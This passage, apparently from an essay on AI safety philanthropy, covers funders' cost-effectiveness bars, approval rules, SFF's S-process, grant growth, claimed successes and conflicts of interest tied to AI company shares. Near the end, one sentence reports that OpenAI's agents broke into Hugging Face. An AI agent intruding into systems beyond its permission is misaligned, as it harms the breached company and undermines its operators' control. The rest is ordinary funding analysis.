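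Because AI has a separate budget, the funder can't move malaria money to AI on the basis of an enormous estimate of its impact, but staff who work on AI also don't have to show that their grants save lives for less than $5,000. In 2026 the funder has had enough money to put off the hardest choices. It expects to commit over $1 billion to AI safety, and GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) announced a similar sum for global health.

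### The bar for impact

Within a worldview, Coefficient Giving compares each grant with a minimum standard. It measures benefits in a unit equal to the value of giving $1 to someone who earns $50,000 a year, and counts a year of healthy life as 100,000 units. It usually wants at least 2,000 units for each dollar it spends, or a year of healthy life for every $50. A near-certain return of 3,000 units per dollar would pass, and so would a 10% chance of 30,000.

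The funder developed this method mostly for global health, but it is easy to work out what the same standard would require of AI grants. Suppose that a catastrophe would cost each of the 8 billion people alive today 40 healthy years. The most the funder should pay to remove one basis point of extinction risk is then:

**0.0001 × 8 billion × 40 × $50 = $1.6 billion**

A programme that spends $1 billion a year would have to remove about 0.6 basis points of risk each year. If future people don't count, Todd's $1 billion per basis point is the only one of the published prices compared earlier that meets this standard.

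The bar rises when the funder finds more excellent grants and falls when it has more money to spend, so a large increase in donations would justify AI grants that the funder would reject today.

### Who approves a grant

Karnofsky, in *Projects, People and Processes*, asked how a few donors can find enough grants that they understand well enough to feel good about. They can examine each project, rely on people they trust, or set up a process. Open Philanthropy relied mainly on people. Toner, in *Our Grantmaking So Far*, described a system in which a specialist investigates a grant, gets permission to express "strong interest" before the applicant does much work, and then seeks final approval from senior staff. In 2017 Open Philanthropy added what it called the 50/40/10 rule:

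- For at least 50% of a specialist's grantmaking, senior staff should understand and support the case for each grant.
- For up to 40%, they may be unconvinced, but should easily be able to imagine agreeing if they knew more.
- For up to 10%, the specialist needs to meet neither condition, and the grant goes through only basic checks for risks to the organisation.

The last 10% gives some protection to an idea that only one person believes in, which is what Karnofsky wanted from having few decision-makers.

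Approval has since become faster. According to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, a typical grant in these areas now needs active approval from only one person besides the investigator. The funder approved a $10 million grant to the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after their first conversation. He received the money to set up an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety.

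Coefficient Giving has cut delays especially for grants that are "clearly above our bar". This saves time on easy decisions, but some of those grants will be worse than they look because of the optimizer's curse. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, has also proposed shorter investigations for lower-risk grants, which is a safer rule if staff can identify those grants.

### Forecasts attached to grants

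Open Philanthropy staff can add forecasts to a grant proposal, such as a 70% chance that the grantee will have employees in two more countries by a certain date. In *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, Prieto (2022) counted 2,850 such forecasts and analysed the 743 that staff had scored as true or false. Their average Brier score was 0.217, against 0.25 for answering 50% to everything, so staff were only slightly better than chance at telling which events would happen.

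The staff's stated probabilities were fairly reliable overall. Events they thought more than 90% likely happened only slightly more than half the time, but there were just eight of them. Forecasts below 10% matter more to a funder looking for hits. These averaged 6%, and 12% of the events happened, so there is no sign in this record that staff exaggerate small chances.

However, these forecasts were mostly about milestones, such as hiring people or winning a company's pledge, and a grantee can meet all of them without making AI any safer. The investigators usually scored their own forecasts, and another 487 were overdue. A colleague of Prieto's suggested that the score is weak partly because staff typically spend only seconds or minutes on a forecast. GiveWell reviewed 198 of its own grant forecasts and also concluded that it had a lot of work to do.

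### The S-process

The Survival and Flourishing Fund relies much more on a formal process. It organises grants for Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded Skype and has long supported work on AI risk. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* explains that the S stands for "simulation". A round works as follows:

1. An applicant normally has to win a Speculation Grant first. This is a quick grant from one of a group of trusted people, called speculators, and it guarantees a place in the round.
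2. A panel of recommenders, 12 of them in 2025, looks through the applications. For each one, a recommender estimates how valuable the first dollar would be and how quickly that value would fall as the applicant received more.
3. The recommenders discuss their disagreements and revise their estimates.
4. Tallinn makes similar estimates about the recommenders, to set how much of his money should follow each one's advice.
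5. Software simulates the spending. Each recommender in turn gives a small amount to the application whose next dollar they value most, until the money runs out.
6. Tallinn makes final adjustments.

For example, a recommender might have $400,000 and two applications. She values the first dollar to project X at 10, and the value of each further dollar falls steadily to zero at $500,000. For project Y, the value starts at 6 and falls steadily to zero at $300,000. She gives the first $200,000 to X, which brings the value of its next dollar down to 6, the same as Y's first. She then splits the remaining $200,000 equally because the two values fall at the same rate, so X ends with $300,000 and Y with $100,000.

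This gives applicants a reason to ask for too much. If X persuades her that it could use $1 million, she will think the value of each extra dollar to X falls half as fast, and she will give X the whole $400,000.

Under this process, strong support from one person helps an organization more than mild approval from everyone. In 2025 the panel had a main track and two smaller ones, called Freedom and Fairness. MIRI received a recommendation for $1.6 million, mostly as a promise to match other donations, and all but $46,000 of it came from the three Freedom recommenders. The fund also created an artificial recommender that averaged everyone's estimates. This artificial recommender gave MIRI nothing and accounted for only $3.58 million of the $34.33 million recommended in the round.

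In Wang's experiment with rejected papers, the average score did better than one reviewer's enthusiasm, which is a reason to doubt this design. Some years from now, the fund could test this itself by comparing the projects that had high average scores with those that only one or two people loved.

### Regranting and shared platforms

Speculation Grants are a form of regranting, in which a funder gives other people or organisations a budget and lets them choose the grantees. Regrantors can move quickly and may know people whom a large funder would never meet. Coefficient Giving regrants on a large scale through GiveWell, but Berger doubts that moving grantmakers from his payroll to a grantee's saves much by itself.

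A new platform, Lightcone Commons, opens the S-process to other donors. *Introducing Lightcone Commons* explains that anyone giving away at least $100,000 this year can take part and choose whose evaluations to follow. The first round should distribute about $20 million. Evaluators receive 2% of the money they direct, according to the announcement *Lightcone Commons*. This pays for work that people often do for free, but it rewards evaluators for attracting donors' money, whether or not the grants turn out well.

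### A much larger budget

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026, and in August it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. The growth seems to have surprised the funder, since Berger had warned in March that its AI giving might not increase dramatically in 2026.

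Individual grants have grown too. The largest is $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may be untrustworthy, will receive more than $70 million over two years. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, will receive $68 million over three years. The funder has made most of its catastrophic-risk grants above $20 million this year.

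Coefficient Giving says it is hurrying because transformative AI may arrive within a few years, and because a wave of new donations may be coming that the field isn't yet big enough to use well. Staff time is now the main limit on the funder's giving, followed by a shortage of people to run new organisations. Its *Project Tailwind* is a public call for founders, with talent scouts and a bounty for anyone who refers a successful founder.

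The table gives approximate figures for the main funders' work on AI safety. Some money may appear twice, because funders also give to one another.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351 million | over $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million |
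| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $34 million | $20–40 million |

Coefficient Giving still provides more than half of the total, so its mistakes affect the whole field. The Long-Term Future Fund worked on a much smaller scale, making over 820 grants worth just under $35 million in total between 2017 and its closure in 2026. Its average grant was about $43,000, and Resolution's grant was some 3,700 times that size.

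### The claimed hits

One of the AI grants Berger is proudest of was a small one, the $250,000 that Open Philanthropy gave in 2019 to a side project by some students connected to Stanford. The project became the training programme ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS), which had five fellows in its first cohort and no permanent full-time staff at the time. Coefficient Giving says MATS now runs several cohorts a year, with around 100 scholars in each, and that over 80% of its alumni work full-time on AI safety and security.

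It is hard to know how many MATS alumni would have entered the field anyway. MATS accepts only 4–7% of applicants, who are already talented and interested in the subject. If 60 of every 100 alumni would have found similar jobs without it, the programme has added 20 people to the field per 100 alumni, not 80. MATS could get a better estimate by comparing applicants it narrowly accepted with those it narrowly rejected. The $250,000 was also only part of the cost, since the programme needed much more money to grow.

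Even a reliable count of the extra researchers would not measure how much they reduce risk, and some of them work at companies that are racing to build more powerful AI. MATS looks like a very good investment in people and may well be a hit, but nobody can yet say how much it has reduced the risk from AI.

The funder's best-known scientific success is David Baker's protein-design laboratory at the University of Washington, which it began supporting in 2017. Coefficient Giving says Baker had trouble finding sustained funding for his plan to use machine learning. The lab later built ProteinMPNN and RFdiffusion, which are now widely used to design proteins, and Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

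The prize is weaker evidence of the grant's success than it appears. Baker was already a leader in the field, and had designed an entirely new protein in 2003, 14 years before the grant. After Google DeepMind's AlphaFold showed how well machine learning could predict protein structures, other funders would probably have become interested too. The grant may have brought important tools forward by a few years. That could be worth a great deal, but mostly through medicines and vaccines that do not yet exist.

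The case is stronger for farm animal campaigns. When the funder entered the field in 2016, the largest groups had budgets of only a few million dollars each, so other donors probably would not have provided the money instead. More than 2,700 companies have since promised to stop using eggs from caged hens, and the funder estimates that this improves the lives of over 250 million birds a year. Companies can break these promises, but people can check whether the hens are still caged.

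Berger also says that the organisation "jumpstarted" the field of AI safety from 2015. It was certainly the field's most important funder, though MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute were already working in it. He is more careful about credit for the R21 malaria vaccine. He lists funding for its late-stage trials among the successes, but says that his colleague Katharine Collins, who helped invent the vaccine as a student, deserves much more of the credit than the organisation's funding.

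### The admitted disappointments

Coefficient Giving names several disappointments. Its grants for gene drives, a way of spreading a genetic change through wild mosquitoes, have advanced the science but haven't saved any lives yet. After Covid-19 it paid for advocacy on pandemic preparedness, but most of the proposed government funding never came. Many of its scientific projects finished without advancing their fields much, and others stalled.

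This list includes no AI safety grants. Berger has admitted that the technical AI safety team made a slow start, but the OpenAI grant appears in neither his list of wins nor the page on hits-based giving. At $30 million, it was one of the funder's most important early bets on AI. If most risky grants fail, ten years of funding AI safety should have produced plenty of failures. Perhaps staff can't yet recognise them, or don't want to embarrass grantees. Either way, outsiders can't compare the number of hits with the number of attempts.

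### Attempts to measure a hit rate

In *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, Peter Hurford proposed testing whether hits-based giving works by adding up the biggest successes of the ten largest foundations between 1975 and 2000, then dividing by their total spending. He would be "pretty convinced" if the result was about as good as giving cash to poor people. He offered $1,500 to anyone who would do the research, and later raised this to $2,000.

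The plan became more detailed once a volunteer came forward. The volunteer would choose five funders that took large risks and five that preferred proven programmes, then pick four grants from each funder's ten largest. Hurford and a colleague would rank the 40 grants without knowing who had made them, and the volunteer would separately estimate each grant's impact. In August 2017 Hurford reported that the study wasn't feasible. Most foundations had no public digital records of their grants, and those that did usually started after 2000.

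The question would have been hard for the study to settle even with complete records. Forty grants are too few when one in a hundred may do most of the good, and a sample of each funder's largest grants would miss successes that started small, such as MATS.

Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team made more than 200 grants in 2025, enough to avoid the problem of small samples. A 10% hit rate would produce about 20 hits from 200 grants, and a 5% rate about 10. If the grants succeeded or failed independently, luck would usually change either figure by only three or four, so one year's grants could distinguish the two rates fairly well.

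Recognising a hit is the harder problem. Campos and Schiff point out in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* that some of the dangers of AI may appear only in the future, which limits useful feedback on what works.

A proper test would therefore have to start before anyone knew the results. The funder would record every grant, along with what would count as a hit for that grant and how likely it thought a hit was. It would choose outcomes more closely tied to safety than hiring or publishing, such as whether AI companies adopt a method and whether that method catches dangerous behaviour in independent trials. People with no stake in the grants would judge the outcomes.

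The test would also need a comparison group. The funder could choose at random among proposals close to the bar, then track whether the rejected ones found other money. Toner explained that Open Philanthropy sometimes used a simpler method, offering less money than an applicant wanted, partly to test its belief that nobody else would pay. Both methods would show whether the grants change anything the funder can observe, though not their effect on extinction risk.

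### Is it still hits-based giving?

In 2016 Karnofsky was looking for ideas that other funders had overlooked. AI safety is no longer one of them. Governments have set up institutes to study it, the largest AI companies have safety teams, and a Fields medallist can raise $10 million for it in 12 days.

However, hits-based giving is defined by how a funder chooses grants, and even a popular cause can include grants that will probably fail. Resolution's $160 million is one large bet on a new organisation and a difficult kind of research. Berger also says that many of the best grants went to organisations his staff helped to create, and Project Tailwind continues that work.

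Other grants now look more like ordinary support for successful institutions. Epoch AI has a record, a product and a growing staff, and its $68 million will probably buy roughly what the funder expects. In venture capital terms, much of the money has moved from seed funding to later rounds, where failures are rarer but the low early prices are gone. This may be the right way to spend $1 billion, but the success of a $250,000 grant in 2019 is poor evidence for it. To match the return on that grant, Resolution would have to do 640 times as much good as MATS has done with its first $250,000.

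Size can also make a funder cautious. Berger expects that working with more donors will make it tempting to avoid risk, but he wants to keep making bets that seem weird. A funder could check whether it is becoming more cautious by publishing how much money goes each year to new organisations, unpopular ideas, and grants that staff think will probably fail.

### Money from AI companies

Much of the expected new money depends on the companies that AI safety groups are supposed to scrutinise. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026 at a record valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. Its seven founders have said they will give away 80% of their equity, and the company has pledged 5% of its shares, worth $75 billion at the listing price, to a public benefit fund.

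Only part of this money is likely to go to AI safety. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) reports that Anthropic named the effects of AI on jobs as one possible use of the fund, and that the company will keep much of its safety research in-house. Many early Anthropic employees also have money to give, because the company matched their donations three to one. OpenAI's foundation owns 26% of OpenAI, a stake worth about $130 billion in October.

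Berger has estimated that AI wealth could add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if both companies go public. Stan (2026) warns in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that independent scrutiny of advanced AI is coming to depend on how highly investors value the companies. Redwood helped investigate OpenAI's agents after they broke into the AI company Hugging Face, and Redwood's main funder is planning around money that may come from AI shares.

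The existing funders have similar ties. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Moskovitz and the organisation now called Macroscopic Ventures took part. Moskovitz has reportedly moved his stake into a nonprofit vehicle, so he no longer stands to profit from it personally. But if the gains pay for grants, his giving still depends on Anthropic's success.

One argument for holding such shares is that they rise when AI companies are doing well, which may be when AI is advancing fastest and safety work is most urgent. The hedge fails if a serious accident or a strict new law lowers the price, because safety groups would then lose money just when people most wanted their help.

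A funder with shares also has a reason to prefer some findings to others. If a safety group's report lowered Anthropic's value by 1%, the company's public benefit fund would lose $750 million, more than twice what Coefficient Giving committed to AI safety in 2025. Even if nobody threatens the group, its staff may avoid projects that they expect funders to dislike.

Personal ties add to the concern. Karnofsky works at Anthropic, where his wife is president, and Berger disclosed in his letter that his wife joined MATS in December 2025. Two leaders of MIRI, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, were recommenders in the 2025 round in which MIRI received $1.6 million.

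Funders can reply that few people understand the field, and that excluding everyone with a connection would leave decisions to those who know less. The S-process bars recommenders from directing money to organisations where they have a conflict of interest, and MIRI's support came almost entirely from a track on which neither man served. Tallinn also funds critics of the industry he invested in. MIRI wants to halt the race towards superintelligence, and AI Lab Watch, which was recommended for $371,000, monitors the companies' safety practices.

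These grants are good evidence that the funders don't simply buy approval, although we can't tell from them which proposals people never wrote. Donors could reduce the problem by selling their AI shares early and spreading the proceeds across other investments. Safety groups would also be freer if they had several funders, including some with no stake in AI. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's matching pledges encourage this, because a group can claim the money only after it finds other donors.
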